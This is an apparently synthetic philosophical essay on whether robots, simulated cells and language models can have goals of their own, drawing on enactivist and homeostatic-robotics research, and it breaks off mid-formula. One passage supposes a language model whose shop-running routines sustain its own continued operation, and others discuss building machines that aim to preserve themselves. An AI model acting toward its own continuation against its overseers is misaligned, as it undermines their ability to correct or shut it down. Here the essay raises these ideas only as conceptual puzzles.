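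Froese and Di Paolo compare this result with Varela's definition of an autonomous system, which has two conditions. The processes must depend on one another for their generation, and together they must form a recognisable unit in the domain where they exist. The swaying roughly meets the first condition, since neither component can produce it alone. But the pair does not clearly form a unit, because the line contains nothing else for it to interact with, and moving along the line has no obvious effect on whether the pair stays together. They propose adding other objects so that the pair would have to act to keep itself going.

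An everyday case suggests that even this might not be enough for a goal. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor sometimes keep stepping to the same side as each tries to get out of the other's way. The pattern sustains itself for a few seconds, and it requires both people. Yet neither wants it to continue, and it would be odd to say that the pattern itself has the goal of continuing.

### Where Di Paolo's robots fit

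Froese and Ziemke classify artificial systems by how they interact with their surroundings and by whether they depend on their own activity to exist.

| Interaction with the surroundings | Exists whether or not it is active | Exists only through its own activity |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | Expert systems, which apply stored rules to questions | A simulated cell that repairs its membrane |
| Through a sensorimotor loop | Most mobile robots | A simulated cell that also moves towards food |
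| Regulates its own sensorimotor loop | Di Paolo's homeostatic robots | None by 2009 |

On this view, Di Paolo's robots are the most advanced of the systems that do not produce themselves. Froese and Ziemke praise them as the most promising way to study regulation. But better regulation would not make the robots' limits their own, because a researcher set them.

This criticism applies more to the robots than to Di Paolo's idea about habits. Froese and Ziemke mention habits only as one of several topics that researchers have studied with such neurons, and they never directly answer the proposal that a habit could be an identity in its own right.

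Froese and Ziemke come closer to an answer when they discuss another machine, EcoBot-II, which runs on fuel cells in which living microbes break down unrefined biomass and release energy. They imagine a version that gathers all its own food. They deny that it would metabolise, because a robot without fuel stops and someone can start it again later. The microbes would die, but they are separate organisms that live in partnership with the robot.

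However, the microbes would power the foraging that keeps them alive, so neither could last long without the other. Froese and Ziemke suggest that this loop might be constitutively autonomous even though the robot is not. They also think similar identities might emerge from the internal activity and movements of ordinary robots, which is close to what Di Paolo says of habits. But they admit that nobody yet has the tools or the theory to detect such an identity, whereas in chemistry researchers can at least look for a membrane.

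The objection can mean at least three things. It may mean that only a metabolising system can have goals, that a system with goals has to be made of suitable materials, or only that some precarious process has to produce itself, whatever it is made of.

### Does it have to metabolise?

If the requirement is metabolism, habits clearly don't meet it. Hammering at mussels doesn't take in matter and turn it into more hammering. Ziemke describes the strictest view of this kind, on which only living bodies have cognition, so even a robot shaped exactly like a human would lack it.

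Meincke (2018) argues in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* that the requirement for an agent to be self-producing is too strong. Meincke accepts that the requirement highlights important differences between organisms and existing robots. But its defenders infer what agency could be from what it is like in known cases, and Meincke thinks neither the evidence nor the concept of agency justifies this inference.

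Every organism we know of metabolises, but this is weaker evidence that goals require self-production than the number of organisms suggests. They all seem to descend from a common ancestor, so they are not millions of independent examples. For most of history, everything heavier than air that flew under its own power flapped its wings, but people who concluded from birds, bats and insects that flight required flapping were wrong. The concept of a goal doesn't seem to require self-production either, since a story about a robot that wants to go home may be far-fetched, but readers don't find it contradictory.

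A follower of Jonas can reply that metabolism matters because it makes an organism's existence depend on what the organism does, and that the argument was never based on counting organisms. But if metabolism matters only because it makes existence precarious, the argument gives no reason to exclude a precarious system that doesn't metabolise. A defender of the requirement would have to show that only metabolising systems can be precarious in this way. Meincke's criticism is also limited, because removing an argument against artificial agents doesn't show that any robot is an agent.

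### Does it need the right materials?

Alvaro Moreno and Arantza Etxeberria made a different argument in 2005, which Froese and Di Paolo discuss at length. Moreno belongs to a group of researchers in San Sebastián who try to explain autonomy through physics and chemistry. They consider the most basic autonomous system to be one that controls the flow of matter and energy through itself, and uses that flow to build itself and to manage its exchanges with the environment.

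Moreno and Etxeberria argue that robots are built from the wrong kind of parts. Natural systems begin with components that are active because of what they are made of, and that can produce new kinds of activity when they combine. Fatty molecules in water, for example, gather into membranes on their own. Cogs and circuit boards are inert, so an engineer has to supply their organisation from outside, and the design always has to be more complex than anything the machine could organise for itself. Moreno and Etxeberria conclude that we should not expect artificial evolution with such parts to produce agency like that of living things.

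This objection is a more serious challenge to robots with habits. In Egbert and Barandiaran's simulations, an unused habit fades because a program subtracts from the weights of its nodes. The memory chip that stores those weights has no tendency to lose them. By contrast, when an oystercatcher stops hammering, its living tissue regrows the bill.

Froese and Di Paolo accept that artificial evolution is a poor way to make actual living systems. They reply that other forms of constitutive autonomy may be possible, and give the nervous system as an example. They draw on a 2006 paper in which Moreno himself and Xabier Barandiaran argue that metabolism builds and maintains the nerve cells but interferes as little as possible with their moment-to-moment signalling. The signalling and the behaviour it controls can therefore form a domain with its own organisation.

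But this example has the same limit as Kohler's goggles. The signalling depends on living cells, so the example can't show that a robot made of inert parts could have values without metabolism.

### A cell inside a computer

If the materials matter, a computer simulation should not be able to produce itself. Bourgine and Stewart's simulated cell is a good test of this because, in a sense, it does produce itself.

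1. A substance called A drifts into the cell through its membrane.
2. Inside, two units of A combine to make one of B, and the inner surface of the membrane speeds up this reaction.
3. The membrane consists of a third substance, C, which gradually decays into a fourth, D. When D drifts away, it leaves a hole.
4. If a unit of B reaches the hole, it sticks there and turns into C, which repairs the membrane.

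The membrane thus helps to make B and keeps it from escaping, and B repairs the membrane. A simplified equation shows how this can keep the cell together. Let *N* be the number of places in the membrane, *h* the number of holes, *k* the rate of decay, *b* the concentration of B and *r* how readily B repairs a hole. Then

d*h*/d*t* = *k*(*N* − *h*) − *rbh*,

and the number of holes settles at *kN*/(*k* + *rb*). If *N* is 1,000, *k* is 0.01 and *rb* is 0.19, the membrane has 50 holes at any time. Suppose the supply of A then falls by half. Since it takes two units of A to make one of B, production drops to about a quarter. If *b* drops in proportion, the number of holes rises to about 174. In Bourgine and Stewart's model, B can also escape through a large hole, which leaves less of it for repairs.

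Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki extended an older simulation of this kind so that the pieces of the membrane could shift. Their cell moves towards places with more of the substance it needs, because its membrane breaks and mends more often on the side facing away from those places. They gave the cell no sensors and no rule for finding food. Froese and Ziemke regard the simulation as a minimal model of how a system's goals can be its own.

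They call it a model and report that researchers in their field disagree over whether such a model could also be the real thing. They use simulations as thought experiments whose consequences are too complicated to work out in one's head. Experiments with actual chemicals, by contrast, produce a real instance.

The objection to a simulated cell is that no membrane breaks when it falls apart, just as a simulated storm doesn't make the computer wet. Only the numbers in the computer's memory change. A programmer can also set *k* to zero, so that the cell lasts forever without doing anything, or save a copy of the cell and restore it after it dies.

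However, some simulations are instances of what they simulate. A program that simulates a chess player really does play chess, because chess depends on the arrangement of the pieces and not on what they are made of. Someone who thinks self-production is also just a matter of organisation could say that the simulated cell really does produce itself. Its membrane depends on other patterns in the program, and these depend on the membrane.

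Moreno and Etxeberria have a good answer to this. In the computer, a processor carries out every step and would run just as well without the cell. The units of B do not do anything, and the program changes the numbers that represent them. A bacterium has no separate processor, because its molecules react with one another directly. But this answer works only for someone who thinks materials matter, because anyone who accepts self-production in any domain will find it hard to explain why computer memory is not such a domain.

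Kiverstein and colleagues also leave open how simulated and actual chemical agents are related. They think their preferred models resemble real agents closely enough for researchers to learn about one from the other. This may well be true even if the simulations only represent agents, since forecasters learn a great deal about storms by simulating them.

The difficulty is smaller for habits than for metabolism. Simulated digestion provides no nourishment, but a program that calculates a robot's next movement can make a real robot move. If engineers put Egbert and Barandiaran's controller into a physical machine, its routines would be real patterns of movement. Only the fading of these routines would be calculated, and that might be made physical too. In the 1950s the cybernetician Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a solution by passing electric current through it, and the threads could dissolve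 again when the current stopped. A robot with connections of this kind would lose its habits through disuse, without a program to erase them. It would still need someone else to supply its wheels and electricity, so it would not satisfy Moreno and Etxeberria.

### Self-production in any domain

The least demanding version of the objection requires only that some precarious process produce itself, and it is closest to Froese and Ziemke's stated principle. Habits are most likely to meet this requirement. In 2022 Froese himself took up Di Paolo's proposal with Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff. Kiverstein and colleagues begin with the two design principles, but say that engineers have found it difficult to make agents that physically produce themselves. They therefore turn to robots with self-sustaining habits, and claim that these habits can ground values and goals in much the same way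 as metabolism does in living things.

The argument for habits has to be that they share the relevant organisation with metabolism. The difficulty of building metabolising robots is no evidence that habits can take metabolism's place. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of drinking coffee every morning, a routine that sustains itself much as smoking does.

A sceptic can ask whether any of this is production. Froese and Ziemke distinguish processes that influence each other from processes that generate each other. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam influence each other through it and may start to swing in time, but each would exist without the other. In a cell, the membrane and the chemistry inside it produce each other. Habits seem to fall in between. Drinking coffee changes how strongly some nerve cells respond to each other, but it doesn't create the cells or the kitchen.

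Habits are more like cells than they first appear. A cell arranges existing atoms into molecules, which then help to arrange more atoms. A habit similarly arranges connections that then help to repeat the behaviour. If making a lasting arrangement of existing parts counts as production in the cell, it arguably should in the habit too. So habits can plausibly meet Varela's condition that the processes generate one another.

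His other condition, that the processes form a recognisable unit, is harder to meet. A habit has no membrane, but that alone need not disqualify it. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that insect colonies can be autonomous without a material boundary. But ants can usually tell colony members from strangers, which they attack. A morning routine has no comparable way to distinguish its own movements from those of getting dressed. Similarly, nothing in the simulated two-eyed robot determined whether its seven repeated patterns were seven units, parts of a single unit, or just seven things it often did.

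## Goals as networks of habits

Those seven patterns would have formed one unit if none could have lasted without the others. Xabier Barandiaran, who designed the robot's controller with Egbert, has worked since 2004 on what such a unit would be. He and his co-authors, including Di Paolo, came to think that an agent's goals belong to a whole network of habits, which can have something at stake that no single habit has.

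### Behaviour that metabolism feeds but doesn't dictate

In *Behavioral Adaptive Autonomy* (2004), Barandiaran proposed a definition of behavioural autonomy. An animal is autonomous in this sense if it keeps its essential variables within bounds by adjusting its own interactions with its surroundings, and if the processes that control this behaviour are "hierarchically decoupled from metabolic (constructive) processes".

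Froese and Di Paolo later relied on this relation, in which metabolism maintains the nerve cells but mostly does not affect their signalling. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, explain it in terms of prediction. Knowing the chemistry that keeps a nerve cell alive helps little in predicting its activity, and it helps much more to know the activity of other nerve cells and what the animal is sensing and doing.

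Barandiaran and Moreno also explain why such a system evolved. In a bacterium, chemical signals can drift from the receptors to the motors fast enough to steer it. In a large animal they would arrive too late, and many of them would interfere with the chemistry that builds and repairs the body. Nerve cells, which appeared about 600 million years ago, send fast electrical signals along separate paths. A signal that makes a muscle contract doesn't supply the energy for the contraction, just as a finger on a light switch doesn't supply the current. The nervous system can therefore take on a vast range of patterns without disturbing digestion or growth.

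However, the decoupling is only partial. Hunger and pain change the activity of the whole nervous system, and an animal whose nerves steer it away from food will starve. Barandiaran describes metabolism as a kind of judge. It indicates whether a way of behaving works, but it doesn't determine which of the ways that work, such as hammering or stabbing, the animal uses.

A system can operate in its own way without having norms of its own, and the two early papers are cautious on this point. In 2004 Barandiaran wrote that behaviour gets its norms from metabolism, through the essential variables. Four years later Barandiaran and Moreno concluded that the limits of viability still come from outside the nervous system, because biological needs set them. They distinguish regulating something from regulating it well. An organism might hold its temperature at a steady 42°C even though the heat was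 harming it. Its control system would be working perfectly but keeping it at the wrong temperature, because the organism's body, not its control system, determines which temperature is good for it.

Barandiaran and Moreno deny that existing robots have norms of their own. But they also suggest another research programme, to build agents that maintain the organisation of their own behaviour, much as a cell maintains its chemistry. This requires behaviour to have an organisation that can break down.

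### From one habit to a network

In *Sensorimotor Life*, Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran (2017) describe agency in terms of organised networks of sensorimotor schemes. A scheme is a reliable way of coordinating movement and sensation, such as walking along a road or drinking from a cup. The term comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that infants build their understanding of the world from such schemes.

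Schemes can help or hinder one another, regardless of how they affect a person's health. Someone who goes to bed early finds it easier to run before work, and the run makes her tired enough to go to bed early again. Watching films until two in the morning makes both harder. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, quotes a passage from *Sensorimotor Life* according to which every scheme can have "positive or negative consequences for the viability of the whole".

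A small extension of the oystercatcher model shows what the network adds. Let *x* be the strength of a bird's habit of walking to the mussel bed and *y* the strength of its habit of hammering, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = tanh(0.8*x* + 0.6*y*) − *x*

and

d*y*/d*t* = tanh(0.8*y* + 0.6*x*) − *y*.

The 0.8 measures how strongly each habit supports itself, and the 0.6 how strongly it supports the other. Neither habit can last alone, because tanh(0.8*x*) is always less than *x* when *x* is positive. Together they each settle at a strength of about 0.81. If a fence keeps the bird from hammering, its habit of walking to the shore fades as well, even though it can still walk there.

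Suppose the bird starts to feed at a rubbish tip, and that this new habit, once well established, subtracts 0.5 from the sum inside each tanh. Both shore habits then fade to nothing. The tip may provide just as much food as the mussels, so the change needn't affect the bird's metabolism, but it destroys a way of living that had kept itself going.

When habits need one another, the whole network can be under threat. Barandiaran and Rama think only such a network amounts to an identity. A lone habit that strengthens itself by recurring "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject", they write. Di Paolo and Buhrmann (2017), in *The sense of agency*, apply the same idea to the experience of acting. In their view, an act belongs to an agent when it helps to assert the organisation that makes up the agent.

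The network is a reason to treat many habits as one way of life, as Di Paolo's proposal does. It also provides a way to tell good habits from bad ones without an engineer having to choose the standard. Pushing against a wall, for example, would be bad for a robot if it left the robot too little practice at its other routines.

But mutual dependence is common in nature. The bees and flowers in a meadow need each other, and equations much like the two above could describe how both decline when a farmer sprays pesticide. Ecologists can identify what is bad for this network without assuming that the meadow has goals. So a theory of goals must require more of a network than that its parts sustain one another.

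### What counts as a goal

Barandiaran and Rama take up this task by asking how a goal differs from an end state. Many scientists have described goals as attractors, states towards which a system tends to move from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Barandiaran and Rama point out that this description doesn't allow for failure, because wherever the marble stops, it has reached an attractor. It would also make death the main goal of every animal, since all animals die. And a goal goes away once someone reaches it, while a system stays at its attractor. A man who has drunk a glass of water, for example, loses interest in the tap.

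They therefore describe a goal as a temporary constraint on behaviour that makes some movements more likely to follow others. They compare it to the slope of an elastic sheet under a rolling ball. The ball's weight stretches the sheet, so its path changes the slopes that guide it. When the ball reaches a hollow, the sheet changes shape and a hollow forms elsewhere. In this comparison, agency lies in how the whole organisation keeps reshaping the sheet, not in the ball, which only follows the slopes.

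This account can explain how a system pursues something that doesn't exist, such as the Holy Grail, a problem that troubled the cyberneticians. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a migrating bird that flies towards a breeding ground which climate change has made useless. Nothing at the destination would satisfy the bird, but its habits of navigation form a pattern in its behaviour that is enough to guide it there.

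Goals also serve other goals. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in his favourite glass. He needs both the drink and the glass, but he can get the drink from the fridge, the pantry, a shop or a café. If one source fails, he tries another. If they all fail, he can't have his ginger ale and has to find some other way to feel at home at the party. Barandiaran and Rama place the maintenance of the person's whole organisation of behaviour at the top of this structure. They call the structure a heterarchy because real goals don't form a strict hierarchy. The ginger ale, for example, may satisfy thirst, nostalgia and a wish to fit in all at once.

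A piece of behaviour is directed at a goal, on their account, only if it meets three requirements.

1. The goal shapes the behaviour from the start. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on the pavement wasn't walking in order to find it, although she does bend down in order to pick it up.
2. The agent can correct for small disturbances on the way, and can find another route or method when something blocks the first.
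3. Success and failure make a difference to what happens next. After a success, the agent moves on to something that fits its other goals. After a failure, it adjusts its method, tries a different one or gives up, and giving up may leave it frustrated or relieved. A faulty washing machine that runs the same cycle over and over fails this requirement.

These requirements exclude the meadow, the most obvious counterexample, but they don't exclude robots. A delivery robot can set off for a flat on the third floor, steer round a pram, take the stairs when the lift is out of order, knock twice, give up and go on to the next address. If its schedule ranks the deliveries, a failed delivery will even change its plans for the afternoon.

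Barandiaran and Rama would call such a robot goal-directed but deny that it has purposes. They say that a robot that stops after finishing its task may only have followed instructions, and that the result makes no difference to it. In their view, a purpose in the full sense requires a precarious network of schemes whose survival ultimately depends on success or failure. The three requirements describe how an agent with purposes behaves, but the network is supposed to make those purposes the agent's own.

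Some human goals also don't seem aimed at maintaining the network. A man who leaves a monastery at forty to marry and open a bar seems to want to end one way of life and begin another. Barandiaran and Rama could reply that he keeps most of his schemes, such as talking, cooking and caring for others, and that his old life had conflicted with some of them for years. That is plausible in many cases, but if any change, however drastic, can count as maintaining the network, it is hard to say what would threaten it.

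### The infant who looks in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on the search error in infants that Wood and Di Paolo had reproduced in a simulation. In the usual experiment, an infant of 8 to 12 months finds a toy at location A in at least three trials, then watches the experimenter hide it at B. If the infant has to wait a few seconds before searching, it often goes back to A.

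Infants make the mistake more often after more trials at A. A wait of about 3 seconds is enough to cause it at 8 months, but at 10 months it takes about 5. Following earlier work by the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a tension between the tendency to move towards A, which practice has built up, and a brief memory of seeing the toy, which pulls the infant towards B.

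One can put this as a simple inequality. Suppose each trial at A adds 0.1 to the pull of A, while the pull of B starts at 1 and fades with a time constant of 5 seconds. After *n* trials and a wait of *t* seconds, the infant goes to A if

0.1*n* > e^(−*t*/5).

With three trials, the mistake appears once the wait reaches about 6 seconds, and with six trials, about 2.6 seconds. If memory fades more slowly in older infants, they will make the mistake only after a longer wait. The inequality does not account for the finding that the mistake disappears again when the wait is very long.

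Other experiments suggest that the practised tendency is a habit of moving rather than a belief about where toys are. Infants who stand up for the trials at B do much better than those who stay seated. If an experimenter carries the infant round to the other side of the table, so that B is now on the side where A used to be, the infant succeeds by moving in the direction it has practised. Infants who only have to look, rather than reach or crawl, don't reliably make the mistake.

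For Barandiaran and Rama, the error is a failure of coordination. In ordinary behaviour, each scheme relies on others. When someone opens a fridge, the arm's movement relies on the legs holding the body up, and the hand's opening relies on the handle being within reach. The infant's crawling towards A relies on the toy being there, but its gaze has followed the toy to B. Each scheme is working as it usually does, but together they don't lead to the toy. An observer can therefore find the error in how the infant's own activities relate to each other, without comparing them with an outside rule.

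This improves on the torpedo, whose distance from its target counts as an error only because of how somebody connected the rudder. The infant also meets some of the requirements for a goal. If someone moves box A while the infant is crawling towards it, the infant changes course. After searching in the wrong place, infants look more at the adults around them, which suggests they had expected to find something.

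Barandiaran and Rama found no study of what infants do when something blocks their way during this task. They also found hardly any record of what infants do straight after the mistake, because the experimenter usually begins a new trial. They rely on psychologists who told them that some infants then go directly to B. This behaviour would be worth recording, because it would distinguish an infant who wants the toy from one who is only repeating a movement.

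It is also hard to say whose error this is. Barandiaran and Rama write that a bare habit has the goal of repeating itself, and by that standard a crawl to A is a success. They need a reason to judge the crawl by the goal of getting the toy instead. The network provides one, because getting the toy connects with playing, exploring and pleasing adults, while crawling to A connects with little else. The same reasoning could settle some of the conflicts that Di Paolo left open, such as the one between a smoker and his smoking. But it gives an odd result for a gambler whose friendships, evenings and holidays all revolve around betting. Betting would then be more truly his goal than stopping, even if he regretted it every morning.

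### Three conditions for agency

The requirements for a goal concern single actions. Earlier, in *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) gave three conditions for something to be an agent.

The first is individuality. The system must mark itself off from its surroundings through its own activity, as a bacterium does by producing its membrane.

Normativity requires that the system regulate what it does according to norms that follow from its own conditions for continuing to exist.

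The remaining condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be the source of what it does. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets this condition, but one that a current carries there does not, although it benefits just as much. Likewise, when a nurse washes and feeds a patient, the patient is not the agent of that care, even though it serves her needs.

Normativity depends on individuality, because a norm of this kind has to be a norm for something. If an observer has to decide where a system begins and ends, the observer also decides, at least partly, what is good for it. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, considers whether agency is an essential property of certain systems or only something people ascribe to them.

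None of the conditions refers to life, as Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?*. Tomczyk argues that the enactive approach can establish autonomous agency in non-human systems that include humans, such as a person working with a machine or an organised group. This extends the idea considerably, but it doesn't yet show that a robot can have goals of its own. All of Tomczyk's systems have some living parts, so each system as a whole still has a metabolism.

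### Language models as a test case

A large language model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It has no living parts and no habits of movement. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to such models and concludes that they are not autonomous agents.

On individuality, they find it hard even to say what the system is. It might be the text the model is processing, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the computer underneath, which could just as well run something else. None of these produces itself. In ordinary use, answering questions doesn't even change the numbers that determine how the model responds.

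A model also fails on normativity because nothing it does puts its existence at risk. Its training measures how far its predictions are from the right answer, but engineers chose that standard of success. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find the errors in its own answer if a user asks it to, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This is less true now, because models trained to reason step by step often correct themselves in the middle of an answer. But the main point doesn't depend on this observation, because a system can check its work carefully and still be using a standard that somebody gave it.

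Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models less severely on asymmetry. A bare model only responds to what a user types. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and engineers have added memory, planning and access to other software, so a model can pursue a task through many steps. They accept that this makes the model more of a source of what happens, and compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs.

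The comparison also shows why asymmetry isn't enough for a model to have goals of its own. The man in the film has a body to keep alive and a wife to avenge, and his notes help him pursue what he already cares about. If a model writes itself a note to finish a report, the note may keep it working on the report for hours, but that doesn't explain why an unfinished report would be bad for the model.

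Someone who doesn't accept the three conditions can reject the verdict. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that language models easily count as agents for philosophers who define the mind by how it processes information. Luciano Floridi, for instance, describes such models as having agency without intelligence. They object that this approach counts too many things as agents, much as Froese and Ziemke objected to a definition of action that didn't distinguish a robot's movements from a draught's. This is a good reason to want a stricter definition, but not yet a reason to adopt the three conditions, because a definition based on reasons or plans would also exclude the draught.

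The three conditions are also less decisive when a system does something to keep itself running. Suppose a company lets a language model manage an online shop, and will switch the model off for good if the shop can't pay for its computer. Over months, the model builds up notes, arrangements with suppliers and ways of dealing with customers that all depend on one another. Its activity would then help to maintain the organisation that produces it. Most people would still say that the company had given the model the goal of making money. The theory would imply the same about the profits, but it is less clear what it implies about the network of routines, which nobody designed and which would disappear if the shop closed.

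### Does the theory free a robot from metabolism?

Work on this theory gives no single answer. In 2004 Barandiaran wrote that it was not yet clear whether an artificial agent could have a mind without autopoiesis, and that Di Paolo's proposal about habits did not necessarily deal with how the autonomy of the nervous system relates to that of metabolism. Twenty years later Barandiaran and Almendros wrote that the processes behind individuality and norms "need not happen at the metabolic scale exclusively".

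"Exclusively" could mean that in some systems these processes happen only in behaviour, so a robot could have them without a metabolism, or it could mean that living things have a second set of norms on top of the first. Barandiaran and Almendros's example is a philosopher struggling to write a good paper, who has a professional identity to maintain as well as a body. Like the example of Kohler's goggles, it fits both readings.

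Barandiaran and Rama do not explain how biological norms pass into the organisation of behaviour and change in the process, which they say is outside the scope of their paper. They add only that the state of the body can strongly influence which actions attract an animal. This is a large omission for anyone who wants to build a robot. If hunger and fatigue only occasionally shift the attraction of different actions, an engineer could leave them out and still have a network with goals. But if they are what makes actions attractive in the first place, a network without them would have no goals.

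Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, the simple precursors of cells, up to human autonomy. That history explains how animals came to pursue more than survival. Nervous systems evolved because they helped bodies find food, and they then made possible routines that the need for food doesn't explain. But the order in which things evolved doesn't settle whether the later ones still depend on the earlier ones. Writing began as a way of keeping accounts and is now used for poems that have nothing to do with accounts, whereas an animal's nervous system still needs the body that feeds it.

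Barandiaran and Rama suggest that researchers could look for pink noise in the behaviour of either kind of system. In pink noise, slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, with power roughly proportional to 1/*f* at each frequency *f*. An agent's behaviour should show this pattern if its goals are nested and its schemes depend on one another at many scales. Researchers have found it in human action and in simulations. A robot whose movements showed it might have a closely integrated network of habits, whereas one that switched among separate routines probably would not. But ordinary electronic components also produce pink noise, so the pattern could at best support other evidence that a robot's habits form one network.

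For an engineer, the theory is most useful as a description of what to build. The robot would need many habits that fade without use and depend on one another, and it would have to act to protect any habit in danger. Egbert and Barandiaran's controller already provides habits that fade. Even without a metabolism, some events would be bad for the finished robot's network, in the sense that they would break it up. A follower of Jonas would accept all this and ask why breaking up the network should be any worse for the robot than spraying the meadow is for the meadow. Barandiaran and his colleagues can reply that the robot tries to prevent the breakup, while the meadow does nothing to prevent the spraying. But a programmed rule that made habits influence behavior more strongly as they faded would produce such efforts too.

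## Other sources of goals: designed needs, general drives, training and interpretation

An engineer could delete a rule that protects fading habits without changing anything else about the robot. Some researchers therefore prefer to start with the body and build robots that the world can damage. Others derive goals from a single drive that would suit any agent, or from the training that shaped a system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has goals if observers can reliably predict its behavior by assuming that it has them. Most of these accounts don't require the system to produce itself, so a robot could satisfy them much more easily than accounts that do.

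### Bodies that can be damaged

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) object that researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask "whose goals?". They think an intelligent agent should aim above all to preserve itself, as organisms do by keeping the state of their bodies within bounds.

Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* points out that a paper cut doesn't threaten a metal robot. Man and Damasio would give the robot a soft skin with electronic sensors, so that it could detect a cut that threatened the parts underneath and start to repair it. The sensors' signals would be its equivalent of feelings. Man and Damasio expect such a robot to find new ways of protecting itself, so that its basic goals and values would be "organically discovered, rather than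 being extrinsically designed".

The soft skin differs from a value system, even though the designers would still have chosen it. A vulnerable body makes some things destructive to the robot, whatever its value system marks as bad. If a programmer reverses the sign of the damage signal, the robot may start to seek out knives, but the knives will still cut it.

However, a soft robot can be easy to damage without being precarious. It would be safest switched off, like Bourgine and Stewart's robot on its table, whereas a starfish would die if it stopped feeding.

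A designer could build in a stronger kind of need. Suppose engineers make a robot out of hydrogel, a watery jelly that shrinks and cracks as it dries. The robot has to keep finding puddles, and once its body has cracked, nobody can restore it. The engineers chose this need, but they can't remove it by editing the program. Being designed shouldn't disqualify the robot from having goals of its own, because sugar would be good even for a bacterium that chemists had built from scratch.

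Froese and Ziemke could reply that the robot looks after a body it didn't make, since soaking up water keeps the jelly from cracking but never makes more jelly. The robot fails if self-production has to be like a cell's. It comes much closer to meeting the least demanding version of their objection, because its moist body does the searching that keeps it moist. So a designed need can be more than a value system, provided the robot would cease to exist if it stopped meeting that need.

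### A network that feeds on digits

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried part of this idea in a program without a body. They complain that earlier "homeostatic" robots, including Di Paolo's light-seeker from 2000, only kept certain numbers within a range that a designer had labelled healthy. Nothing the robots did could damage the machinery that controlled them. Man and colleagues wanted a network whose ability to compute would depend on what it was computing.

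Their network learns to recognise handwritten digits. Its learning rate determines how much its connections change after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lower this rate, and those from 5 to 9 raise it. The researchers compare the digits to cups of beer and coffee, which a drinker has to tell apart to stay suitably alert.

1. The network looks at an image and predicts which digit it shows.
2. At regular intervals, for example after every 100 images, it can "ingest" the current digit or reject it.
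3. To decide, it simulates its own learning on the last 100 images, once with its present learning rate and once with the rate it would have after ingesting the digit.
4. It ingests the digit if the simulation with the changed rate classifies those images more accurately.

The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that, for instance, every picture of a zero counted as a nine. When they made no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. When they swapped a pair after every 100 images, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept learning. It raised its learning rate in periods of rapid change but hardly lowered it again in calm ones.

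This result about adapting to change is useful, although Man and colleagues did not compare their method with the standard ones that adjust learning rates automatically. They also claim that accurate recognition is desirable to the network itself, because mistakes can harm it, and that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game".

Their pseudocode doesn't support this. There, the effect of ingesting a digit depends on the label the network predicts, even if that label is wrong. If the network misclassifies a 2 as a 7 and ingests it, its learning rate goes up, as it would after a real 7. By the researchers' own comparison, a person who drank beer thinking it was coffee would become more alert.

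Letting the true digit determine the effect would easily correct this. Even then, a falling learning rate would do the network little harm. The rate starts at 0.005 and changes in steps of 0.0005, so ten steps down would bring it to zero. At zero the network stops learning, but it still classifies images and can still test whether a higher rate would help, so it may well recover. If it didn't, a programmer could type in the old rate. The learning rate is therefore more like a battery's charge than the water in the hydrogel robot.

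### Self-concern

The philosopher Matthew Sims agrees with Man and Damasio about whose goals should count, but sets stricter requirements for the body. *Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims, 2022) imagines a robot that recognises threatening dogs 99 percent of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. The robot performs its designers' task very well, yet seems to lack something basic to intelligence. Sims calls this "self-concern", a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its own continued maintenance.

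Sims argues that self-concern in living things requires at least three features, and that even all three may not be enough. An organism controls the flow of energy between itself and its surroundings, and uses that energy to maintain and produce itself. Sims thinks that a machine without this kind of need can't have self-concern. He adds that a body that never wears out wouldn't need to produce itself, which is a reason to build robots from materials that decay.

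The parts of an organism that touch the world provide information about the organism's own condition as well as its surroundings. Pressure on a fingertip indicates that something hard is there and, if great enough, that the skin is about to tear. Soft materials could do the same for a robot. For example, if its skin took longer than usual to spring back after a knock, the delay would be a sign of damage.

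Finally, the parts of an organism share a "common fate" with the whole. Liver cells keep the liver working, and the liver helps keep alive the body that feeds them. If all the cells in someone's body began to compete for food, each might look after itself as a bacterium does, but the body would die. Most robots' parts don't depend on the whole in this way; for example, carrying the robot to its charger doesn't make a motor last longer.

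Sims suggests building a machine with a simpler system inside it, such as a colony of microbes that supplies electricity. At first, the designers would program the two to support each other. Sims hopes that tasks arising from their interaction would then replace the programmed ones.

Engineers could test whether this had happened by deleting the original instruction to feed the microbes. If the robot still fed them, its behaviour would no longer depend on that instruction, which would be good evidence that it had developed an organisation of its own. It would be weaker evidence of concern, since the robot might keep feeding the microbes out of a habit that no longer benefited the robot or the microbes.

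Sims says no machine has self-concern yet. He is much closer to Froese and Ziemke than Man and Damasio are, because he requires the system to produce itself to some degree. But he refuses to decide in advance whether an artificial metabolism would have to resemble a biological one, and he suspects people who do are relying on a prejudice in favour of living things.

### Keeping one's options open

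A designer who doesn't want to choose a robot's needs could give it a drive that isn't defined in terms of food, water or damage. Empowerment is the best-developed proposal of this kind. It measures how much an agent's actions could influence what it senses afterwards. An agent that maximises empowerment moves towards situations where its different actions would have different effects.

Let *A* be the agent's next action, *S′* what its sensors register afterwards and *s* the present state. Empowerment is

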